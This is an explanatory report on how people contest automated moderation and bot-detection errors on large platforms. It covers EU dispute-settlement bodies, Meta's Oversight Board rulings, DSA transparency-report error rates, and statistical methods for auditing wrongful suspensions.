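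The Commission discussed Article 21 with the largest platforms and the national regulators at a workshop on 20 October. On 13 November it published the *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study it had commissioned in 2025. The study concludes that the system is working and developing but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. It examines five problems: which decisions are eligible, how platforms and dispute settlement bodies exchange information, how users learn about the bodies, what the bodies charge, and whether platforms carry out the rulings. The study does not represent the Commission's position on whether any platform has broken the law.

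On 17 November the Centre reported that the talks were continuing. By then Meta had become somewhat better at sending material about suspended accounts, but users of all the platforms still often could not get a meaningful outcome. An agreed list of material should help people suspended over their posts, but people suspended as bots also need regulators or a court to decide whether a dispute-settlement body may hear their case.

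## What the Oversight Board has decided about automated enforcement

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, which no dispute-settlement body in the EU can do. But this power covers posts, and people whose accounts Meta has banned cannot appeal to the Board. In June 2026 the Board ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time, at Meta's request, and found the ban justified.

### What the Board can order and what it can only advise

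Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Board in 2018, when public trust in the company was very low, according to The Star's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in five years of work* (2025). Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), the Board will have between 11 and 40 members, who judge whether Meta's content decisions fit the company's policies and values, and also consider human rights norms on free expression.

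Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), someone who disagrees with Meta's decision on a post must exhaust Meta's own appeals before asking the Board to review it. If the decision is eligible, Meta issues a reference number, and the person has 15 days to submit the case. A committee of Board members chooses which cases to hear, and a panel of five normally decides each one. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult.

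If the Board orders Meta to restore or remove a post, Meta must do so within seven days unless this would break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way where it can. The Board's recommendations about policies and systems are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

The charter limits the Board to the powers it lists, which do not include reviewing users' appeals against account bans. The EU's dispute-settlement bodies accept some of these appeals. A banned person also cannot ask the Board to review the post that led to the ban, because the Oversight Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* require an appellant to have an active account on the service where the post appeared. Under the bylaws, users will be able to bring profiles to the Board "in the future".

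### Earlier rulings on automated removals

Automated classifiers now decide whether a post stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer, as the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes. The Board's early cases about these systems all concerned posts.

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms for a health campaign. A nudity classifier removed the post, although Facebook's rules allowed nudity for this purpose. Facebook restored the post after the Oversight Board selected the case, then argued there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway in January 2021. It recommended that Facebook get better at recognising text on images, tell users when automation had removed their posts, and let them appeal to a person. It also asked Facebook to audit a representative sample of automated removals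 and publish how many it reversed.

Meta improved its software's ability to read text on images. The Board later reported that over 30 days in 2023, this change sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. A ruling on one post can therefore lead to human review of thousands of others without anyone having to appeal, though the figure doesn't measure how many of those posts the reviewers left up.

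The next case concerned a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man with batons. Meta keeps banks of images that it has judged to break its rules, and software removes any post that matches an image in them. Meta had added the cartoon to a bank by mistake, and in January 2022 the software removed a copy that a user had posted 16 months earlier. 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon, and 98% won, yet Meta left the image in the bank until the case reached the Board.

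Around 210 successful appeals had therefore restored individual posts without correcting the source of the error. The Board recommended that Meta recheck images that attract many successful appeals, remove mistaken entries quickly and publish the error rates of its banks. A bot detector could fail in a similar way if a bot operator's accounts shared a genuine petition and the platform listed the link as suspicious. Supporters who won appeals would get their accounts back, but the system would still flag the next person who shared the petition.

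After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed certain kinds of posts. In December the Board ruled on two posts that Meta had removed during this period. One showed the aftermath of a strike at or near al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and the other showed a hostage begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta's software had removed the hospital video and then rejected the user's appeal without human review, because the classifier had rated the video as very likely to break the rules.

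Meta restored both videos with warning screens after the Board took up the cases. The Board ruled that the original removals were wrong and also objected to Meta's decision not to recommend the restored videos to users. The Board made no new recommendations to Meta, and on 11 December Meta's thresholds were still below their earlier levels. A platform that expects an AI swarm before an election could lower its thresholds for bots in the same way, when real campaigners are most active.

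Meta's HIPO system looks for the company's enforcement mistakes, but it can miss them. In a case about an Urdu-language news report on the Taliban, the Oversight Board found that HIPO never reviewed the wrongly removed post. Meta had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers to the system, and the post was too low a priority. Meta restored the post and lifted the restrictions on the account only after the Board selected the case.

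In all of these cases Meta reversed its decisions before the Board ruled. Its staff could evidently recognise the errors once they examined the posts closely, but Meta's ordinary appeals had not led them to do so.

### What Meta has done with the recommendations

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says Meta had implemented about 75% of the recommendations made between 2020 and 2025, which would be roughly 245 of the 326. A clearer help page and a rebuilt classifier count equally in that percentage, so it is a poor measure of whether automated enforcement has improved.

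Meta has been less willing to disclose how often its systems are wrong. In a 2021 case about a post on the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, the Oversight Board asked for error rates. Facebook acknowledged that it had separate figures for human moderators and automation but refused to share them, saying the Board did not reasonably need them to decide the case. The bylaws allow Meta to refuse on this ground or for legal, privacy or safety reasons.

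Meta has since said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything posted, but this overall figure does not show whether people or software make more mistakes. In their October 2026 statement on the No Kings suspension, the Oversight Board's co-chairs said Meta often cites the number of accounts it removes but has no public metrics that show how well its enforcement works. The Board had asked for such metrics after Brazil's 2022 election, as part of a framework for judging Meta's election work.

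### The first ruling on a permanent ban

In 2021 the Oversight Board reviewed Donald Trump's indefinite suspension from Facebook and Instagram. Its first ruling on a permanent ban came on 4 June 2026, in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*.

Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025 and referred five of the account's posts to the Board. Two showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third used a sexual slur against her. The fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, falsely placed the incident in the account holder's country and called for the couple to be deported. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) dates the posts from December 2024 to July 2025.

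The journalist got Meta to act by complaining to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed the post with the slur and gave the account a strike, a formal mark against it that lasts a year. After a second review, Meta identified the threats and banned the account. The account did not quite have enough strikes for an automatic ban, so Meta used a separate rule that allows a ban for a single sufficiently serious violation.

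The Board upheld the permanent ban because it judged the bullseye images to be credible threats to the journalist's life. The images had no value as public debate, and the account holder had kept breaking the rules after repeated warnings. The Board concluded that no milder measure would have protected the journalist.

Yet the Board found that Meta had treated both people unfairly. The journalist had faced the threats for too long, and someone without her contacts would have had no recourse. If Meta had reacted to the posts sooner, the account holder would have had more chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour.

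The case is a poor test of automated bans because internal experts reviewed the account and the violations were real. But Meta answered all of the Board's questions, and its answers showed how its penalties work.

### More than 750 public comments

The Board invited public comments from 20 January to 3 February and received more than 750 that met its terms. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or believed it had given the wrong reason. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban.

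Many commenters believed that no human had looked at their case, even on appeal. One, on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, wrote that the appeal "feels like a second automated step". Commenters also said they had received no explanation, could not appeal or could not download their content. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's support service, and Meta then banned that account for evading the first ban.

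The commenters chose to come forward and the Board didn't investigate each complaint, so the comments can't show how often Meta bans people by mistake. Still, they are consistent with the complaints the Board has received since 2020 and with Constantin's report that people can often appeal only to more AI.

### Instagram's missing middle penalties

Meta restricted the threatening account ten times before banning it, including seven times for 30 days each. But these restrictions only stopped the account from broadcasting live, so its owner could still publish ordinary posts, including the ones with the bullseyes.

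Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content policies, though it does suspend Facebook accounts. An Instagram user can therefore go from losing live broadcasts to losing the whole account. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so the milder penalty has no effect on most small accounts. The Board suggested temporarily preventing users from posting, which is similar to X's read-only mode.

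Meta's published rules do not make this clear. According to one page, a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes; according to another, after ten. SMEX (2026), a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, had complained that the Board's announcement of the case gave too little detail to judge the ban. In its response to the ruling, SMEX noted that Meta's Transparency Center does not disclose how Facebook and Instagram suspensions differ.

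Intermediate penalties would also help people whom a detector mistakes for bots. Instead of permanently banning a suspected account, Meta could stop it from posting for two days while its owner responds. An innocent owner would lose two days of posting but keep the account, and a swarm could not post during the review. A two-day pause could still silence an organiser during a march, so Meta would need to review such cases faster.

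### The Board's principles for account bans

Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations. It said it expected to make recommendations in later account cases. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* calls the June proposals recommendations. The distinction matters because the 60-day deadline in the bylaws applies to recommendations and advisory opinions.

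Under the principles, a platform should promptly tell users which rule they broke, what penalty it imposed and how to appeal. It should also tell them what part automation played. Users should be able to see their past violations and the progress of their appeal on a dashboard, even after a ban.

These principles cover behaviour as well as content, so they could apply to somebody banned as a bot. But naming the rule would not help that person much if the rule were just "inauthentic behaviour". The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires platforms to give the facts and circumstances behind a decision.

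The Board says users who appeal should be able to explain their case in writing and see the platform's justification. It adds that an appeal is ineffective if the platform puts the decision through the same automated process again. It also says human reviewers should have priority in "edge cases", especially where one violation is enough for a ban.

A platform could follow this last principle and still miss many of its worst mistakes. If it sent appeals to a person only when the classifier's confidence was between 40% and 60%, someone wrongly rated as 99% likely to be a bot would never reach a reviewer. In the hospital video case, Meta's software rejected the appeal because its confidence was so high. A platform would also need to have people review some of the high-confidence cases, or those in which the appellant supplies new evidence.

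The Board also wants platforms to publish the number of accounts they disable under each rule, broken down by region and language. It wants them to report how many bans followed government requests and how many cases they referred to law enforcement. The list does not include appeals or reversals, so a platform could publish everything on it without revealing how many bans it had later found to be mistaken.

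Meta promised in January to carry out the Board's decision and update its page on the case. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) lists Meta's implementation as pending. It is unclear whether Meta has since responded formally to the principles. Meta has committed to letting EU users explain their complaints in writing, which matches one of the principles, but it made that commitment to the European Commission rather than the Board.

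### Why mistaken bot bans remain unreviewed

The June ruling was the Board's first on a permanent ban, so the Board had never decided whether Meta was right to ban someone permanently as a bot. Its next account case will not decide this either. That case concerns an Instagram account that Meta disabled in February 2026, which had Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

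Two users had reported the account, and a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules. The Board labels the case a user appeal, but its announcement says Meta referred it and the account holder never appealed. Meta wants advice on how to judge an account by its name, picture or description when it has posted nothing else. The Board's advice could matter for new accounts with few posts, though this one was banned for extremism, not automation. The Board should rule by early March 2027 under its 90-day target.

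The bylaws also exclude spam from the Board's review unless Meta changes its mind. They do not define spam, and not every account a detector flags is a spammer. But if Meta removes a post as spam because it thinks a bot wrote it, the user probably cannot appeal to the Board. Together, the spam exclusion and the rule on accounts keep both hidden posts and banned accounts out of the Board's review.

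Users in the EU may be no better off, because Appeals Centre Europe's *We're here to help* also rules out disputes over whether an account is fake or a bot. Both bodies could therefore turn away a wrongly flagged person without examining the evidence.

Meta could refer a mistaken bot ban to the Board, as it did with the threats case. The No Kings suspension would have been an obvious candidate, since Meta had admitted the error and the public still did not know exactly what caused it. Instead, the Board's co-chairs commented on it in a statement, which did not require Meta to disclose anything.

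The Board would need more than its usual evidence to review such a ban. Its standard case file contains the post, basic information about the user and the history of Meta's decisions, but not the behavioural records that a bot case depends on. Board members already have to keep Meta's information confidential, so they could examine these records without revealing them to attackers.

### Criticisms and the Board's replies

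The most basic criticism is that Meta controls what the Board may review. Under the bylaws, Meta can change which cases users may submit if it consults the Board and gets consent from the managers who oversee the Board's finances. The Board cannot expand the range of cases by itself. Meta, most of the trustees and most of the Board must agree to any change to the charter.

Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board could not help users who complained about lost accounts, and that it still has no mandate to accept such cases. He also credits Meta with doing more than most social media companies to address these problems, partly through an AI support assistant. Another member, Paolo Carozza, said the Board and Meta had discussed account cases for well over a year, but it was too soon to say whether users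 would ever be able to appeal suspensions, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025).

Meta also funds the Board through a trust, to which it had promised $280 million by 2022. The Board says Meta cannot withdraw money from the trust or remove members. These safeguards protect members who rule against Meta, but they do not oblige the company to keep paying.

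In May 2026 Meta committed more money to keep the Board running through 2028. Shopifreaks put the amount at $13 million, while Quartz (2026) reported that it had not been disclosed. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations. But according to a summary on Ground News, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly and might end it after 2028. Platformer's sources said staff expected another round of layoffs.

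Speed and scale are harder to fix. The Board decided the threats case 135 days after announcing it, missing its 90-day target. McConnell writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Meta's services have only a few billion users, so most of those accounts must be fake, but even a tiny error rate would produce far more mistaken bans than the Board could review.

The Board says it chooses cases that raise problems shared by many users, so that its recommendations can help people whose appeals it never hears. The breast cancer case supports this argument. But the approach depends on Meta adopting the Board's advice, and the June ruling on account bans contained no formal recommendations.

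## Finding the errors that nobody appeals

Appeals, dispute settlement and Oversight Board cases all begin with somebody who objected to a decision, or with a case that Meta chose to refer. These records leave out people whose replies X has hidden without telling them, and people who gave up on a suspended account and opened a new one. Counting them means checking restrictions that nobody complained about. Platforms already do some of this checking. In the EU, the largest ones have to publish how accurate their automated systems are, but the published figures contain very little information about wrongly suspended accounts.

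### What the harmonised reports contain

The DSA requires online services to publish data on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms to publish it twice a year. Companies used to choose their own formats and labels. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes the common machine-readable template that replaced them. The first reports using the template were due in late February 2026, and those from the largest platforms cover the second half of 2025.

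Platforms report how many restrictions they imposed on their own initiative, how far they relied on automation, and how users' appeals ended. An appeal can end without a decision, for example because the user withdrew it, and the overturn rate depends on whether such appeals are counted. If a platform receives 1,000 appeals, reverses 300 decisions, upholds 500 and leaves 200 undecided, its overturn rate is 30% of all appeals but 37.5% of those it decided.

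The largest platforms must also report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave something alone. Precision is the share of restricted items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. Precision matters most to people who are wrongly restricted, because a system that leaves nearly everything alone can have very high accuracy even if many of its restrictions are wrong.

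### Why the stated error rates can't be compared

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures that eight platforms reported for July to December 2025. The table covers six of those platforms. The actions are restrictions that the platforms imposed in the EU, on their own initiative, for breaches of their terms. The last column is calculated from the three before it.

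| Platform | Actions | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied share of test cases that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 96% | 52% | 100% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 97% | 73% | 100% | Under 2% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 94% | 95% | 84% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 96% |
| X | 20.9 million | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 75% |
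| YouTube, without ads | 30.0 million | 86.4% | 0.15% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Suppose a platform tested its system on one set of cases, of which a share *v* broke the rules. With recall *r* and precision *p*, the system misses v(1 − r) of the cases and wrongly restricts vr(1 − p)/p of them. Accuracy is what remains:

accuracy = 1 − v[(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p]

For TikTok, the expression in square brackets is 0.085. TikTok's accuracy is 91.8%, so its error rate is 0.082 and *v* is 0.082/0.085, or about 96%. TikTok's figures fit a test in which almost every case broke the rules, while YouTube's fit one in which about 1% did. A test with so few innocent cases can show how many of TikTok's removals were right, but it is a poor way to measure how often TikTok removes innocent posts.

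YouTube's row shows that a system can have high accuracy and still miss nearly all violations. Its system caught about one in 700 of the rule-breaking items but was 98.9% accurate, because nearly everything it left alone was harmless. Facebook's accuracy of 100% must be rounded, since a precision of 96% means that some decisions were wrong.

Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same cases, because with that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%. Snap may have averaged the figures across several systems or countries in different ways. Snap released its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) on 27 February and published a second version on 1 April.

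The platforms also find their mistakes in different ways. TikTok's 97.6% is the share of automated removals that later checks confirmed, according to Global Dating Insights. TikTok removed about 112 million items in that half-year, 93.8% of them without human review, so roughly 2.5 million automated removals would have been mistakes. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The apparent tripling of the error rate, from 0.8% to 2.4%, may not be real, because the later report was the first to include comments.

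In a DSA report from before the common template, X used the numbers of appeals and successful appeals to represent its possible error rate. This measure misses wrongful restrictions that go unnoticed, because nobody appeals them. X's newer precision figure of 99.8% must come from some other check, since most people don't appeal, but readers can't tell from the number alone who did the checking or what evidence they saw.

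All of these figures combine spam with nudity, fraud and other violations, so none of them is an error rate for bot detection.

### Meta's and X's worldwide figures

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the most informative published method. People review a sample of the content Meta has restricted and label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta then estimates the share of all such restrictions that were correct, with a 95% range for sampling error. This method finds mistakes whether or not anyone has appealed.

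Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision for that quarter at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted over 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. These add up to about 53 million wrongly removed items worldwide in three months, more than the nearly 50 million decisions that platforms reversed after internal appeals in the EU in two years. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

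These figures are lower than the 96% and 97% in Meta's EU reports, but both sets could be right. The lower figures cover the whole world and include human reviewers' decisions, while the EU figures describe automated systems.

To count its mistakes, Meta estimates precision for each type of harm and applies it to the number of removals of that type. If a type has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader category, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). This can hide a problem in a small category. If Meta removed 10,000 items under a rarely used rule and 4,000 of the removals were wrong, using a broader category's precision of 91% would produce an estimate of only 900 mistakes.

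The number of wrongful removals can also fall because a platform removes less. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. If precision stayed constant, cutting removals by 74% would also cut wrongful removals by 74%. People who follow the rules would benefit, but the detector would be no better at distinguishing them from rule-breakers.

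Meta defines precision in terms of content. For accounts, it instead publishes the share that its systems detect before any user reports them. Meta (2026) told a committee of British MPs that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that it had detected 99.9% of them this way. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because it also counts genuine accounts that Meta wrongly disabled before anyone reported them. If one in 1,000 of those actions was wrong, Meta disabled or restricted about 1.1 million genuine accounts in three months. If one in 100 was wrong, the total was about 11 million.

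The number of fake accounts that Meta acts against also varies a lot, from 687 million in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Its actions against fake accounts rose by more than half from the third quarter to the fourth. Attackers may have created more accounts, or Meta may have loosened its detectors and caught more real people by mistake. An error rate for accounts would help show which happened.

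X's totals are similarly hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) reported that X suspended 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024 and removed another 464 million as spam. Spam thus made up about 99% of the accounts X removed. X told British MPs that it suspended 800 million accounts in the whole of 2024, according to *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026). But the enforcement totals in X's *Global Transparency Report* for the second half of that year exclude spam and platform manipulation, the category in which a person mistaken for a bot would most likely appear.

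### Two records of the same decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without undue delay, to a public Transparency Database run by the Commission. Each entry gives the grounds, type and dates of one restriction, and says whether automation played a part. Entries don't identify the user or the content, so the public can use the database to count restrictions but not to look up an account and judge whether the platform was right.

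The new reports use the same categories as the database, so the two should match. Trujillo and colleagues tested this with all 630 million statements that the eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. For each platform, they looked at actions it took on its own initiative under its terms, and compared the number in the database with the number in its report.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
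|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions as it had sent to the database, although its two counts for advertisements nearly agreed. TikTok sent nothing on 36 days, and half of its statements arrived more than 17 days after the decision.

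X submitted only about 220,000 statements, all about illegal content. It reported making almost all of these decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. Anyone using the database to find out how often software alone restricts people would therefore get the wrong answer for these three platforms.

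Trujillo and colleagues suggest that separate teams or workflows produce the two records and that companies interpret terms such as "partially automated" differently. X scored 1 out of 5 for its database entries and 4.67 for its report, which fits this explanation. The researchers had no access to the companies' internal processes, so these causes are inferences. They recommend clearer definitions and an automatic check of each report before publication.

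Account bans are particularly hard to study in the database because it has no clear way to record them. More than three-quarters of Meta's 237 million statements had the content type "other", and Meta labelled all of these as accounts. That suggests around 180 million statements about accounts in six months. Trujillo and colleagues propose recording separately whether a restriction applies to an account or a post, which would make these cases easier to find.

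Some restrictions are lawfully missing from the database. When a platform owes no statement of reasons, as with deceptive high-volume commercial content, it has nothing to submit. If a filter mistakes a shopkeeper for a commercial spam bot, the restriction may leave no public record. Outsiders can't tell which of X's missing spam entries the exception covers and which X should have submitted.

Spam is also the category in which people review the fewest decisions. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 10.9 million pieces of ordinary content as spam in the EU, 99.4% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). For bullying and harassment, the automated share was 15%.

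### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to find unappealed errors is to draw restrictions at random from a platform's complete log and have people judge each one again. The log must include hidden replies and unannounced cuts in reach as well as suspensions. Reviewers should not know what the detector concluded, and they should also see some accounts it never flagged. Otherwise they may assume that every account they review is a bot.

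The sample can be fairly small. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If about 2% of restrictions are wrong and the estimate should be within half a percentage point, reviewers would need to check a random sample of 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,000 restrictions. This number hardly changes with the size of the platform. The reviewers would find around 60 mistakes, and the platform could say with 95% confidence that between 1.5% and 2.5% of its restrictions were wrong. At the 300,000 suspensions a day that X's head of product described in April 2026, that would mean 4,500 to 7,500 people wrongly suspended each day.

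If each case had one reviewer and took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 750 hours, a trivial amount of work for a large company. Bot cases could take longer because the reviewer needs login records and posting times as well as posts. Checking these records also makes the method intrusive, since the people involved never asked for a review.

X already uses a version of this method. It says that before it launches an automated rule, it draws a statistically significant sample and has people check every item. After the launch, it watches for sudden changes in the number of actions, complaints and reversals. But the filter that wrongly suspended accounts in March 2026 failed because of a bug, and a sample taken before launch cannot catch a fault that appears later. Repeating the random check every month would reveal such a fault, even if the people affected did not complain.

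Reviewers make mistakes too, and when errors are rare this can distort the result badly. Suppose 2% of restrictions are wrong. Reviewers recognise 90% of the wrongful ones, but also mistake 3% of the real bots for people. They will report

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%

as wrongful, more than twice the true share. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more precise. If the platform knows both of the reviewers' error rates, it can correct the estimate: (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) gives 2% again. To learn those rates, it has to slip in accounts whose nature it already knows. Convincing swarms are the hardest to include, because the platform may have caught only the clumsy ones.

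Using several reviewers reduces errors if their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers and a tie-breaker are each wrong 10% of the time, the final judgement is then wrong 2.8% of the time. If a well-written fake profile fools all three for the same reason, the extra reviewers add nothing. A paid badge doesn't help in such cases. Eucrim reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because users could buy a blue checkmark without meaningful identity checks.

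Reviewers also need to be able to answer "can't tell", because forcing them to choose would hide their uncertainty. If they judge 2% of cases wrongful and cannot decide another 10%, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 12%, even before sampling error.

### Why rare languages need their own samples

A sample of 3,000 restrictions can miss a serious problem affecting speakers of a less common language. If 0.2% of a platform's restrictions affect Maltese speakers, the sample will contain about six such restrictions. Even if one in five restrictions on Maltese speakers were wrong, there would be a 26% chance that those six included no errors.

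Reviewing 3,000 cases in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 72,000 reviews. With 500 cases per language, the total falls to 12,000 and the margin of error for an error rate near 2% widens to about 1.2 percentage points. That is still precise enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 2%. To get an overall rate, the platform must weight each language by its share of all restrictions, or Maltese would count as much as German.

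It also needs reviewers. In the same pre-template report, X listed 1,275 content moderators, of whom 1,117 had English as their primary working language. One had Bulgarian as a primary language and one had it as a secondary language. X could not have assembled two independent Bulgarian-language reviewers and a tie-breaker from that team.

The number of human reviewers is shrinking elsewhere. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and that software alone made 94.1% of its 104 million removals. Meta's figure fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 within months, according to Social Media Today (2026). A few dozen people could still carry out a random audit, but they would need to cover the right languages.

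The DSA already requires accuracy figures for each official language. In the first harmonised reports, only Facebook and Instagram provided them for all 24, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, which is a poor substitute because a figure for Latvia combines Latvian speakers with Russian speakers, and a figure for Belgium combines speakers of three official languages.

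### Comparing groups

Even complete figures for each language can mislead if they give only precision. Precision depends on the base rate, so it will be lower in a language with proportionally fewer bots, even if a person's risk of being flagged is the same in every language.

The false-positive rate avoids this problem. To estimate it, a platform needs to review a sample of flagged accounts to count the mistakes and a sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many genuine accounts there are. Comparing overturn rates would take less work, but people who speak the language of the appeal form well are more likely to appeal and to win.

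A difference between groups can have several causes. Speakers of one language may post at unusual hours because many of them live abroad, or share an internet address because their provider has too few. The platform would have to compare people with similar habits to find out whether the language itself matters. Comparisons by disability or ethnicity are harder, because platforms usually don't know these things and should be wary of collecting them. Volunteers could give this information to independent researchers instead, though they may differ from other users.

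### Sparing some flagged accounts

A reviewer sees an account at one moment. A platform can learn more by watching the account over time, but a suspended account produces no activity to watch. The platform could therefore leave a small random share of flagged accounts unrestricted for a few weeks, then judge them on what they did.

If a platform suspends 300,000 accounts a day, sparing 1% of one day's suspensions would leave 3,000 accounts to observe. Some would start posting a coordinated message, which would confirm the flag. Others would behave like ordinary people, arranging to meet friends and going quiet at night, which would suggest the flag was wrong. The platform could also compare how many of the spared and the suspended users were still using it a month later, which would show how many people give up after a wrongful suspension.

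The test would expose other users to harm, because about 2,940 bots would stay active if 98% of the flags were right. Limiting how many people the accounts' posts can reach would reduce the harm, but it would also change what the accounts do and restrict the visibility of the genuine ones. A platform should leave out accounts flagged for fraud or threats, so the result would not apply to those flags. Running the test in the week before an election would also be reckless, even though that is when organisers are most likely to look like a swarm.

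Coordinated groups are particularly difficult. If a platform suspends 399 of 400 linked accounts, the remaining account has no others to coordinate with and may look innocent. The platform would therefore have to spare or suspend whole groups. Because accounts in the same group tend to be all genuine or all fake, the platform would learn little more from 3,000 accounts in ten groups than from ten independent cases. Leaving a 400-account swarm active is also much riskier than leaving scattered spammers active.

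Random survival would at least tell the operator little about how the detector works, which is also the point of Cloudflare's random blocking.

Patient operators could still defeat the test by keeping their accounts dormant. Many genuine people also post nothing for weeks, so observation would leave a group of silent accounts that nobody could classify. A phone or email challenge would classify some of these accounts, but it would wrongly fail genuine people who cannot complete it.

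### Planting test accounts

Outside researchers can't exempt accounts from a penalty, but they can set up accounts that they know belong to people, so they don't need a reviewer to decide who is human. A team could ask 200 people to open and run accounts by hand, and have half of them do things that might trigger a detector, such as posting on the hour or reading hundreds of pages in quick succession. If a platform restricted many more accounts in that half, the behaviour would be a likely cause. The team could also record whether a notice arrived and whether an appeal worked.

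Small tests give only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. If 100 accounts run for a month without a single restriction, the monthly rate could still be as high as 3%. Measuring a rate near 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 accounts, each with its own phone number and a person willing to use it.

New accounts are also unrepresentative. Katyal's classifier relied heavily on an account's age and followers, so new test accounts would probably attract more flags than ordinary users' accounts. Recruiting people who already have accounts would make the tests more representative, but those people would risk losing accounts they care about. Test accounts may break a platform's terms if they misrepresent who runs them, and a company that recognised them could treat them more leniently. Regulators could reduce both problems by authorising the tests and keeping the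 accounts secret from the platform.

### What auditors and researchers have been able to check

The largest platforms must undergo an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, which included 21 platforms and two search engines. Auditors gave 19 of these 23 services a negative overall opinion, though only 6% of their opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier.

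Several of the auditors' findings concern people trying to contest a decision. Many statements of reasons lacked information about automation or how to seek redress, and statements were often late or missing when the restriction began. The auditors' negative opinions on the duty to tell users the outcome of a complaint rose from 15% to 24%. Some platforms had prematurely restricted the content or account data that a complaint was about.

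Auditors also found problems in the published statistics. Some transparency reports lacked accuracy and error-rate indicators or did not match the company's internal data. Controls on what platforms sent to the Transparency Database covered only part of the process, so some statements were duplicated and others never arrived. Auditors gave three negative opinions and seven positive opinions with comments on the duty that includes accuracy by language.

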